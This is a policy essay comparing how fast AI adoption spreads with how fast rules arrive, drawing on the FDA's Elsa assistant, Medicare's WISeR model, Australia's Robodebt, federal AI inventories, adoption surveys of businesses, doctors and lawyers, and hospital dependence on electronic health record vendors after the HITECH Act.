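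By this estimate, AI could shorten response times considerably, even if it caused some defeats in court. But the Trump administration is deregulating aggressively, so the department may use the extra speed to remove rules. Faster drafting helps people keep control of decisions only if officials want to write rules that protect that control.

The choice of supplier is also a problem because Google, which makes Gemini, has the same parent company as Waymo, whose self-driving cars the department regulates for safety. If the department asked Gemini to draft rules on self-driving cars, it would be relying on a sister company of a business those rules would govern. There is no evidence that Gemini favors Waymo.

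### Medicare's WISeR model

In February 2024 CMS told private Medicare plans that they could not deny care based on an algorithm that ignored a patient's individual circumstances. In January 2026 CMS began using AI to help review requests for care in traditional Medicare. The program, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One contractor in each state uses AI and other tools to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's existing coverage rules. The treatments include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery.

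Doctors can request approval before treating a patient, or treat first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. AI can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and they and their patients can appeal if Medicare later denies the claim.

CMS has good reason to check some of this care. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Some of that spending was waste or fraud, and patients do not benefit from a product that does not help their wounds.

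The way contractors are paid gives them a reason to refuse too many requests. Each contractor receives a share of the money its reviews save Medicare, reported as 10% to 20%, adjusted for the quality and speed of its work. At 15%, refusing a $30,000 implant could earn it $4,500 before adjustments, while approving the implant would earn it nothing. The clinician who must confirm the refusal also works for the contractor. CMS limits the incentive by auditing the contractors, and it can penalize them for wrong refusals. The House Appropriations Committee was still worried enough to vote in September 2025 to block the model's funding, but the model started on schedule.

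An official evaluation of the first full year cannot appear before 2027. Savings will be a poor measure of success, because wrong refusals also save money. Appeals will miss many errors. In private Medicare plans in 2023, people appealed about 12% of refusals and won about 82% of those appeals, according to KFF. The appealed cases were probably the strongest, so a smaller share of the other refusals may have been wrong.

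### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take to correct automated enforcement. The scheme used simple data matching and arithmetic, not AI. The government took each welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported every two weeks. If this suggested an overpayment, the recipient had to disprove it or owe a debt.

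Suppose a student received benefits for six months while earning nothing, then earned A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging the year's earnings gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 two-week periods, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. The system would calculate a debt even though the student had reported everything correctly. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year, and the automated system could send that many letters in a week.

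| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may be unlawful |
| July 2015 | The scheme starts, with an automated online version the next year |
| January 2017 | The national ombudsman begins investigating a surge of complaints |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone, and a court declares one debt invalid |
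| May 2020 | The government promises refunds of A$721 million |
| June 2021 | A court approves the settlement of a class action |
| July 2023 | A royal commission publishes its findings |

The scheme ran for more than four years, including almost three years after the tribunal ruling. In the class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It found that about 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

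Australia had tribunals, courts and an ombudsman throughout. But the tribunal's decisions were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases, and because the department did not appeal them, no court considered whether averaging was lawful. The ombudsman's 2017 report recommended fairer procedures but did not settle that question. When a woman sued in 2019, the department canceled her debt, leaving her little to argue in court. The department could therefore correct individual cases and keep using the method that caused the errors.

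A modern AI system might do better than Robodebt, for instance by detecting that the student's payslips covered only half the year. It could also make mistakes that are harder to identify. Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could show why averaging was wrong, but a claimant may be unable to work out why a language model flagged a file as suspicious.

### The case for adoption

Regulators without AI also make mistakes, mostly by failing to inspect. In 2024 the Associated Press found that about 2,000 drug factories had gone without a routine FDA inspection since before the pandemic. If AI can help inspectors find the most dangerous factories, even an imperfect ranking by risk may protect more patients than the old schedule did.

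The amount of information to review is growing too. The FDA is testing clinical trials that report results to it in real time, including an early Amgen trial in lung cancer. An expert interviewed in Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026) expects almost every part of the agency to need much better AI tools to handle the data. Lawyers quoted by Law360 have advised clients to use their own AI tools to keep up with the FDA's. If AI lets companies prepare longer and more frequent submissions, an agency without it must hire more people, take longer or read less carefully.

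This is a strong argument for using AI to find documents and problems, but a weaker one for expecting faster rules. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that even the FDA's fastest guidance would probably take a year. AI can summarize industry comments in minutes, but officials still have to agree on what to do about them.

### When both sides use the same model

A regulator's check is most useful when it catches mistakes the company missed. Suppose companies' AI tools miss 10% of the serious safety problems in their submissions, and the FDA's AI also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1%, or 10 out of 1,000 problems. If both sides use the same model in the same way, they may miss the same 100.

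A human reviewer who misses 20% of problems is half as reliable by this measure. But if that reviewer's mistakes are independent of those the company's AI makes, only 20 of the 1,000 problems will get past both. An agency that replaced its reviewers with a more accurate model could therefore let five times as many problems through.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So the FDA's move from Claude to Gemini would not by itself give it an independent check on companies that use Claude.

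Fakhouri suggests that if the FDA explained how its AI assistant worked, companies could label their data in ways that helped both the reviewer and the assistant. That could make reviews faster and more accurate. But a company with access to the model behind the assistant could rewrite a weak submission until the model raised no objections. The FDA would be safer if it explained which data its assistant needs but kept some of its tests secret, and had people examine a random sample of original files without AI.

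### How to tell which effect is larger

The FDA could randomly assign similar applications to reviewers with and without Elsa, and plant errors in copies of old applications to see who found them. If reviewers using Elsa worked faster and caught as many errors, that would support adopting it. If they caught fewer, or did worse once it was switched off, the agency would be losing expertise in exchange for the time it saved. Because Elsa's underlying model has changed, the FDA could also run old submissions through both Claude and Gemini and count the problems that both missed.

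Independent doctors whose pay did not depend on the result could recheck random samples of WISeR approvals and refusals, including refusals that nobody appealed. Comparing the health of patients in the six states with similar patients elsewhere would show whether the savings came from cutting useless care. The Transportation Department could publish how long each AI-drafted rule took from idea to final text, and how many of those rules courts struck down.

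None of these tests directly measures whether a regulator responds sooner to new dangers. At the FDA, a direct test would measure the time between the first reports that a medical AI tool was failing and the agency's action against it. Elsa could halve the time needed to review new products without shortening that delay, unless the FDA used some of the time saved to look for failures in products already on sale.

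## Comparing the speed of adoption with the speed of rules

To judge whether a rule came in time, a researcher needs to know when it took effect and how widely AI was used by then. The dates are on public record, but the data on use are much weaker. Most sources count the people or organizations that use AI at all, and few show how many decisions it influences.

### Federal inventories

Civilian federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory has about five times as many entries as the 2023 one, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends on which count is used for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses to 3,611. Brookings gives 69%, which fits ExecutiveGov's 2024 count of about 2,133. The 1,757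 figure matches the first version of the 2024 inventory, described in MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700*, so agencies apparently added more uses later.

Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 69% increase shrinks to about 51%. The inventory also includes pilots and projects that had not started, which together made up nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies gave a status.

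The number of high-impact uses is the closest available count of AI decisions about people. Agencies listed 445 for 2025, up from 351 in the equivalent category for 2024. But the 2025 count uses a narrower definition. The Biden administration included systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration includes only those that are a principal basis for it. Brookings found 32 uses that lost the label between the two inventories, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. FedScoop counts 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but agencies decided were not.

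Waivers are a poor measure of how often agencies go without the safeguards. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention any waivers. The Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document search tool that it did not class as high-impact. Agencies may prefer to reclassify a tool as not high-impact, because doing so requires no waiver.

The inventory also omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which do not have to submit one, so GAO, Congress's audit office, left the Pentagon out of its review of inventories. Under OMB's reporting guidance, a civilian agency can list "generating first drafts of documents" once, however many employees do it. An OMB official said more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. The reporting form has no field for the number of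 users, the number of decisions or how often staff reject what the AI produces.

### The Census Bureau's business survey

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The survey represents all American businesses with employees except farms, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). It leaves out government agencies and the armed forces, and groups law firms with accountants, engineers and other professional services.

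*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Most of that increase came from the new question, since firms that used AI only for tasks like bookkeeping or marketing could now answer yes.

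Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In health care and social assistance it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the health care consultancy Kent Applied. The bureau changed the question again after President Trump signed an order on September 29 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so businesses now answer questions about "Super Intelligence or SI." Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that the question still mentions the old name, which should limit the confusion. In the first survey with the new term, the health care figure fell three points, but it had moved that much between surveys before.

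Before this last change, the share of businesses using AI was growing by about 8 percentage points a year. In the earlier model, a six-year response came too late if adoption grew by more than 6.7 points a year. The comparison is only suggestive, because the model counts decisions, while this survey counts a business as a user even if only one employee used AI once.

Other measures of business use give very different results:

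| What counts as adoption | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A firm used AI in the last two weeks | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| A person used generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| A firm paid for AI during the month | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| A respondent's organization regularly used AI | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 |

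The first two figures come from the same Census data, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), and differ because large firms use AI more. The third comes from a survey of individuals described in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the last two, which come from the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey. Ramp's figure covers only spending by businesses in its own data, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the payment data as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, about twice the Census rate.

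Even the higher figures may reflect light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years. Similarly, when the Census Bureau asked firms about jobs in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% said AI had reduced their workforce and 2.3% said it had increased it. This is some evidence for the skeptic's fourth premise, because a firm that has kept its staff can more easily return to working without AI.

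The Census survey also gives some warning of future growth, because businesses report whether they plan to use AI in the next six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use it within six months, and use in June matched that figure (Federal Reserve, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using AI six months later (U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)). By November 1, 25% were using it. A legislature that wanted a law to take effect at a certain level of adoption could use these answers to prepare.

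### Figures for doctors and lawyers

The American Medical Association (AMA) asks doctors whether they use AI for specific tasks. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% used AI for at least one task, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81%, a figure that includes the 9% of doctors who were uncertain which AI tools their practice offered.

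Doctors use AI mostly for reading and paperwork. In early 2026, 39% used it to summarize research and standards of care, and 28% used it to document visits and billing. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The AMA warns that its surveys are not strictly comparable, partly because it has added tasks to the list.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices can show that companies are offering more AI to hospitals, but not how much of it doctors use. The list grew from 950 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,200 by July 2025. It counts products the agency has authorized, so a device in 1,000 hospitals adds as much to the total as one that nobody bought. It also leaves out exempt decision support, general chatbots and Epic's sepsis model.

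The American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey found that 30% of lawyers used AI, up from 11% the year before. The ABA Journal reports that use ranged from 18% among lawyers working alone to 46% at firms with at least 100 lawyers. These figures are two years old, and newer ones come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in adoption.

One of them is 8am, formerly AffiniPay, which sells software to law firms. In its surveys, the choice of question can reverse the trend. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of legal professionals who personally used generative AI at work rose from 27% to 31%, while the share who said their firm used it fell from 24% to 21% (ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025)). More people in 2024 were unsure whether their firm used it, but the firm figure still falls, from about 27% to 25%, when unsure respondents are excluded.

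The company's next survey, in the autumn of 2025, found that individual use had more than doubled in a year (LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026)). But its figure for 2024 was 27%, not 31%, apparently because it counted only general-purpose tools. Law360's *The 2025 AI Survey* (2025) also found an increase. More than half of the law firm attorneys it surveyed used generative AI, up from less than a third in 2024.

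Figures for whole firms vary even more. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) reports that 26% of legal organizations were actively using generative AI. In another 2025 survey, 80% of respondents said their firms were "using or exploring" it, mostly in pilots (Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*). The 80% could include firms that have only discussed AI.

### How to make the comparison

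A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose one act of delegation, such as using AI to draft replies to patients. A rule about drafting should not get credit for controlling diagnosis.
2. Fix one starting date for both adoption and rules. ChatGPT's release suits generative AI, but not older tools such as Epic's sepsis model.
3. Measure how heavily people use AI as well as whether they use it. If 72% of doctors each used AI in one visit out of 20, it would play a part in 3.6% of visits (72% ÷ 20).
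4. Grade each rule on the scale used earlier for professional rules, from advice to a reserved decision.
5. Record when the rule took effect and whom it covers, then find the level of adoption closest to that date. The date a legislature passed the rule can mislead, as Colorado's original AI law never took effect.

Applied to the four sectors, the method gives the following results. "No figure" marks a cell that none of the sources above can fill.

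| Sector and act | Adoption at the first guidance | Adoption at an early binding rule | Latest adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: using generative AI for work | 27% in 2023 (California bar, November 2023) | 27% in 2023 (one federal judge's order, May 2023) | More than half, autumn 2025 |
| Medicine: drafting replies to patients | 9% in 2024 (medical boards' statement, April 2024) | 9% in 2024 (California disclosure law, January 2025) | 19%, early 2026 |
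| Civilian government: AI as a major basis for decisions about people | No figure (OMB policy, March 2024) | 351 listed uses (OMB safeguards, December 2024) | 445 listed uses in 2025, under a narrower definition |
| Defense: software that ranks targets | No figure (responsible AI memo, 2021) | No specific rule | No figure |

None of these figures satisfies the third step, because they do not measure how many legal tasks, messages, benefit decisions or strikes AI influenced. A percentage of doctors is also not comparable to a count of government systems. The surveys are national, while some rules cover only one state or courtroom.

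In law, the first guidance came when roughly a quarter of legal professionals used generative AI. That share has since at least doubled. There is still no new binding nationwide rule for lawyers, although their existing professional duties have applied throughout.

In medicine, California's rule seems to have come early, when about one doctor in 11 used AI to draft replies, but it only requires health care providers to tell patients that AI wrote a message. It exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, and it doesn't set a standard for how carefully the provider must read them.

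In civilian government, the first safeguards were due about eight months after OMB issued its policy. The Trump administration replaced that policy in April 2025 and gave agencies another year to comply. In early 2026, more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use still lacked some of the required information about safeguards, according to Brookings. The missing information doesn't prove that agencies skipped tests, and several agencies filled in gaps around the April 2026 deadline. But the government would look much faster if we measured to the date of the first memo rather than the date agencies complied.

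The defense row is almost empty. The Pentagon's count of chatbot users does not measure how much the military relies on targeting software, and its directive on autonomous weapons barely covers that software.

The comparison partly supports the skeptics. Guidance reached lawyers and doctors when most of them did not yet use AI for these tasks. But the third premise requires binding rules on who decides, and the table contains no American rule that reserves any of these four acts for a person.

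### How the definition decides who is ahead

If doctors reach lock-in when 40% of them use AI, the threshold in the earlier model, then California's law took effect well before lock-in. Adoption, measured by drafts of replies to patients, was about 9% at the time and only 19% a year later.

If adoption means any use of AI, it had already reached 48% in the AMA's 2024 survey, so the same law came after lock-in. The conclusion differs only because the definition of adoption does, since the doctors, the survey and the law are the same in both cases.

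The narrow definition is better for judging this law, because most AI that doctors use does not write to patients. But a narrow figure can also lead legislators to overestimate how much time they have. Adoption for diagnosis was still only 17% in early 2026. AI could influence many more diagnoses than that figure implies if doctors come to depend on its summaries of charts and research before diagnosing patients.

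### The missing override rate

The most useful missing statistic is how often human reviewers overturn AI outputs. An office where staff examine every recommendation can look the same in adoption figures as one where they approve everything without checking, and an override rate could help distinguish the two. Some hospitals and agencies may already have this data in their software logs, but none of the national sources described here collects it.

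An override rate can still mislead without an error rate beside it. In this invented example, reviewers in two benefits offices overturn the same number of AI recommendations, and every one they overturn is wrong:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 120 |
| Recommendations overturned | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
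| Share of errors caught | 100% | 17% |

Office A's reviewers catch every mistake and Office B's miss 100, but both offices would report that staff overturned 2% of recommendations. To tell the offices apart, someone would have to recheck a random sample of files without seeing what the AI recommended.

Agencies already report in OMB's inventory whether a high-impact system has trained operators and an appeal process. OMB could use the same inventory to collect how many recommendations each system made, how many staff overturned, and how many errors independent reviewers found in a sample. The Pentagon could give Congress the same figures for targeting software in a classified report.

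Collecting the figures every year would show whether people were losing effective control even where adoption had stopped growing. If the AI's error rate stayed at 12% while the override rate fell from 10% to 2%, reviewers would be letting more mistakes through. If both rates fell together, the AI might simply have improved.

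## Electronic health records after the HITECH Act

The skeptic's fourth premise is that delegating decisions to AI stays reversible until rules arrive. AI is too new to show what happens 10 or 15 years after an institution adopts it, but electronic health records are old enough. American hospitals were slow to give up paper until Congress paid them to switch. Their experience helps test the premise because it shows how fast a slow sector can change and how much of that change it can undo.

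### The payments and penalties

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009 as part of an economic stimulus package. It offered hospitals and doctors up to $27 billion through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. To qualify, a hospital had to show "meaningful use" of certified software, for instance by entering drug orders electronically for more than 30% of patients on medication. Hospitals that already had electronic records could also claim the money.

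Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014) describe the formula for HITECH payments to hospitals in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. For most hospitals, the first Medicare payment was $1.77 million plus $200 per annual discharge, with the sum multiplied by Medicare's share of inpatient days. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a 50% Medicare share would get about $1.9 million. Payments then fell each year by a quarter of the first payment, so this hospital would get about $4.7 million over four years. Medicaid paid on a similar basis.

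The penalties came later. In October 2014, Medicare began withholding a quarter of the yearly rate increase from hospitals that did not meet the standard, and that share later rose to three quarters. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, report that 98% of eligible hospitals took part in the incentive program and received $21.8 billion, as did 60% of eligible office-based providers, who received $16.2 billion.

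### How much time the payments removed

Only short-term acute care hospitals could claim the incentive payments, so Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared them with ineligible hospitals, using data from 2008 to 2015. The sample had 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, according to Gnagey (2017), in *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*. Adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The increase in annual growth was therefore 7.9 points larger for eligible hospitals (7.8 using the rounded figures).

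A rise from 10% to 50% would take very different amounts of time at these rates:

| Pace | Points a year | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals before the payments | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| Estimate for the later period without payments | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Eligible hospitals with the payments | 14.2 | 2.8 |

The middle row subtracts 7.9 from 14.2, on the assumption that eligible hospitals would have sped up somewhat anyway, as ineligible ones did. By this estimate, the payments shortened a 40-point rise in adoption by about three and a half years, rather than the ten suggested by a simple before-and-after comparison. That still changes the outcome in the earlier model, where lock-in also came after a 40-point rise and rules took six years. The rules would have arrived about four months before lock-in without the payments, but more than three years after it with them.

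Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect. They followed 854 independent hospitals and compared those that could expect large payments relative to their operating costs with those that could expect small ones. Adoption rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Without the act, they estimate, it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, so the act sped up adoption by about two years. Because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted anyway, each additional adoption cost about $48 million, several times the price of a typical system.

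The two studies measured different things. Dranove and colleagues' data ended in 2011, the first year of payments and well before the penalties began. Their method would also miss any influence that affected all eligible hospitals equally, such as a general belief that paper records would soon be replaced. They counted a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for either of two advanced functions, which nearly half had already done by 2008.

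National adoption figures are usually based on a much stricter test. *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals* puts adoption at 9.4% in 2008 and 83.8% in 2015. But Everson and colleagues point out that the 2008 figure counted only hospitals with all ten functions on a list. Another 41% had seven, eight or nine of them, and 73% of hospitals said they had at least partly installed electronic records. A hospital with nine functions would have become an adopter by adding one more. If Adler-Milstein and Jha used the same test, as seems likely, some of the growth they measured came from hospitals finishing systems they had already started.

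The strict figure may also have misled policymakers about how much time they had. The White House cited it without explaining the test, so readers could easily conclude that 91% of hospitals still worked on paper, when many had already chosen a supplier.

### Dependence on record companies

Hospitals can still work on paper, but they do it poorly. In May 2024 a ransomware attack left Ascension, which ran about 140 hospitals, without access to its electronic records. Staff wrote notes and drug orders by hand, some hospitals diverted ambulances, and Ascension took about five weeks to restore the records everywhere. This shows that hospitals depend on electronic records, though they are not quite locked in, since few want to return to paper.

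Lock-in is easier to find between hospitals and the companies that supply their record systems. TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment* describes a survey by the research firm KLAS of hospitals that use Oracle Health, the second-largest supplier. Nearly a third said its main product was not part of their long-term plans. Another third said they might leave, or wanted to but could not. The survey did not separate these two answers, so the share that felt trapped could be much smaller than a third. Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, so some do manage to leave.

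Many of those hospitals moved to Epic, the company behind the sepsis model. In 2025 Epic supplied 43.7% of acute care hospitals, Oracle 21.9% and Meditech 14.7%. Regulators often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. These three alone score about 2,605, above the 2,500 threshold that long defined "highly concentrated" in American antitrust policy. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score for hospital records was 1,452 in 2012. Over the next six years, Epic's share of acute care beds rose from 20.6% to 46.5%.

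Abulibdeh and colleagues estimate that leaving Epic costs a large health system hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. A hospital that switches has to convert its data, redesign its work and retrain its staff, and it treats fewer patients while people learn the new system. More and more doctors also arrive already trained on Epic, because most teaching hospitals use it.

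The paper argues for breaking up or regulating Epic's dominance, but it also gives the company's side, which is that no law makes hospitals choose Epic, customers rate it highly, and a shared system makes it easier to send a patient's records to another hospital. *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies* supports the last point with a survey in which 73% of hospitals with Epic shared care summaries outside their own system, compared with 32% of those with Cerner (now Oracle Health) and 27% of those with Meditech. This sharing benefits patients, and it is also an example of the increasing returns that Arthur described.

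It is unclear how much of this the HITECH Act caused. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that its deadlines favored companies that could already manage large installations. But hospitals were also merging and moving to a single system, which would have helped Epic even without the Act, and there is no comparison group for an entire market.

### Rules on data sharing

If hospitals could move and exchange data easily, leaving a supplier would cost less. For years the government relied mostly on persuasion. In September 2016 the federal health officials DeSalvo and Washington (2016), in *By The Numbers*, wrote that companies supplying records to 90% of hospitals had agreed to voluntary commitments on the flow of health information. That December, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which prohibited "information blocking", meaning practices that unreasonably interfere with access to electronic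 health information or its exchange. Enforcement took much longer:

| Date | Step | Years after HITECH |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The Cures Act prohibits information blocking | 7.8 |
| April 2021 | The detailed rules start to apply | 12.1 |
| September 2023 | Record companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation | 14.5 |
| July 2024 | Hospitals and doctors face lower Medicare payments | 15.4 |

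By the usual measure, more than four in five hospitals had adopted electronic records before Congress banned data blocking. Hospitals had used these records for years before a company could be fined for violating the ban.

The ban may still have helped. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports a decline in complaints from the organizations that pass records between hospitals, though some companies may still block data often. Regulators continue to receive thousands of claims, according to *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026).

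Epic also faces antitrust scrutiny. Texas sued the company in December 2025, alleging that it monopolizes the market for electronic health records (Landi, 2025, *Texas AG's lawsuit alleges Epic monopolizes EHR market*). In August 2026, *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating how Epic grants or withholds access to data. Epic denies anticompetitive conduct.

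Dependence also makes the strongest penalty hard to use. The government can withdraw certification from a company that blocks information, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare penalties. Withdrawing Epic's certification would expose more than 40% of hospitals to those penalties for something their supplier did. Medicare can grant them exceptions, but they would have to replace the software eventually or keep asking for more.

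### AI inside the record

Hospitals can now adopt AI quickly through their electronic record systems, as they did with Epic's sepsis model. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyze a national survey of hospitals. The share using predictive AI connected to their records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Of the hospitals using it, 80% had AI from the company that supplied their record system, 52% had AI from another company, and 50% had built some themselves.

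In 2024, 90% of hospitals using Epic, the leading record system, used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Epic's system does not account for the whole gap, because its customers tend to be larger and richer. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems were also far more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones (86% compared with 37%), regardless of supplier.

What hospitals delegate to AI seems to be linked to who supplies it. Among hospitals with AI from their electronic health record vendor, 53% used predictive AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those with AI solely from other sources. The survey cannot show whether vendors encouraged this use. Recommending treatments reaches the third level of delegation, well beyond storing a chart.

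Most hospitals said they tested at least some of their models:

| Test | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The trend is encouraging, but hospitals were reporting on themselves, and only about half of the invited hospitals answered the survey. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it tested for bias. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. A small rural hospital that buys a ready-made model may therefore be the least able to discover that the model fits local patients badly.

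AI scribes are spreading through the same channel. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of 2,784 American hospitals using Epic in June 2025 had adopted a scribe listed in Epic's online marketplace. This is a broad measure of adoption, because it includes every hospital in a health system that had begun to install one, even if few doctors used it. In the AMA's early 2026 survey, only 28% of doctors used AI to document visits and billing.

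Even so, AI scribes reached most Epic hospitals within 31 months of ChatGPT's release, without a HITECH Act to pay for them. If no hospital had used them before the release, adoption grew by about 24 points a year. Some had, so the true pace was slower, but it may still have exceeded the 14.2 points a year that electronic records gained with billions of dollars in subsidies. Hospitals had already done the slow work of putting their data on computers, which made later tools much easier to adopt.

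Epic was also developing more than 200 AI features of its own in August 2025, including assistants for doctors, patients and billing staff, according to *Innovation and Disruption* from HFMA, an association of health care finance professionals. Epic could therefore compete with companies that need its marketplace to reach hospitals. Chang and colleagues are less worried about dependence. They note that hospitals increasingly use outside or in-house AI for billing and scheduling, and take this as a sign that hospitals are not tied to their record company's tools.

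Because the market for record software is concentrated, a rule for a few companies reaches almost every hospital. From January 2025, a federal rule required certified record software to give hospitals information about how its predictive tools were developed and tested. In October 2026, the health department eliminated these "model cards" as part of a rule that it expects will save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule removes 14 certification requirements and revises seven, but delays decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though small hospitals have little power to insist on it.

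### How far the comparison holds

Electronic records mainly store information, and people still make the decisions. Record systems may also be much harder to replace than AI models. A hospital that changes its record system has to move decades of patient data, but changing an AI model may require moving very little. For example, a hospital could replace one AI scribe with another and keep all its old notes. The FDA took only about three months to move Elsa, its AI assistant, from Claude to Gemini.

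That advantage shrinks when the AI is part of the record system. A hospital can turn off Epic's prediction tool and buy a rival's, but that tool still needs access to the data in Epic's system and a place on the doctor's screen.

Switching to another model also does not return decisions to people if the staff who used to make them have left. The history of electronic records offers little guidance on this kind of dependence, because hospitals that bought record systems kept their doctors and nurses. Returning a decision to people could be easier than changing a record system if the staff are still there and have kept up their skills, or harder if they are not.

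The benefits of electronic records also complicate the comparison. Dranove and colleagues cite a review in which more than 90% of studies found positive effects, though other research found small savings and only limited improvements in care. Adler-Milstein told Gnagey that the money might not yet feel well spent but would after another decade of improvements. A hospital that keeps a system because it works better than paper has not lost control. The payments may have been worthwhile even though they left hospitals dependent on a few companies.

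Congress could have protected hospitals better by attaching stronger data-sharing conditions to the payments. In 2009 many hospitals wanted the money and had not yet committed to a system, so suppliers would have had a strong reason to comply. By 2016 most hospitals had chosen one, and the government had to rely more on penalties. But the technical standards for exchanging records were immature in 2009, and strict conditions might have delayed the whole program or favored the wrong standard. The payments worsened this Collingridge dilemma by shortening the time Congress had to learn what to require.

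## Old government computer systems

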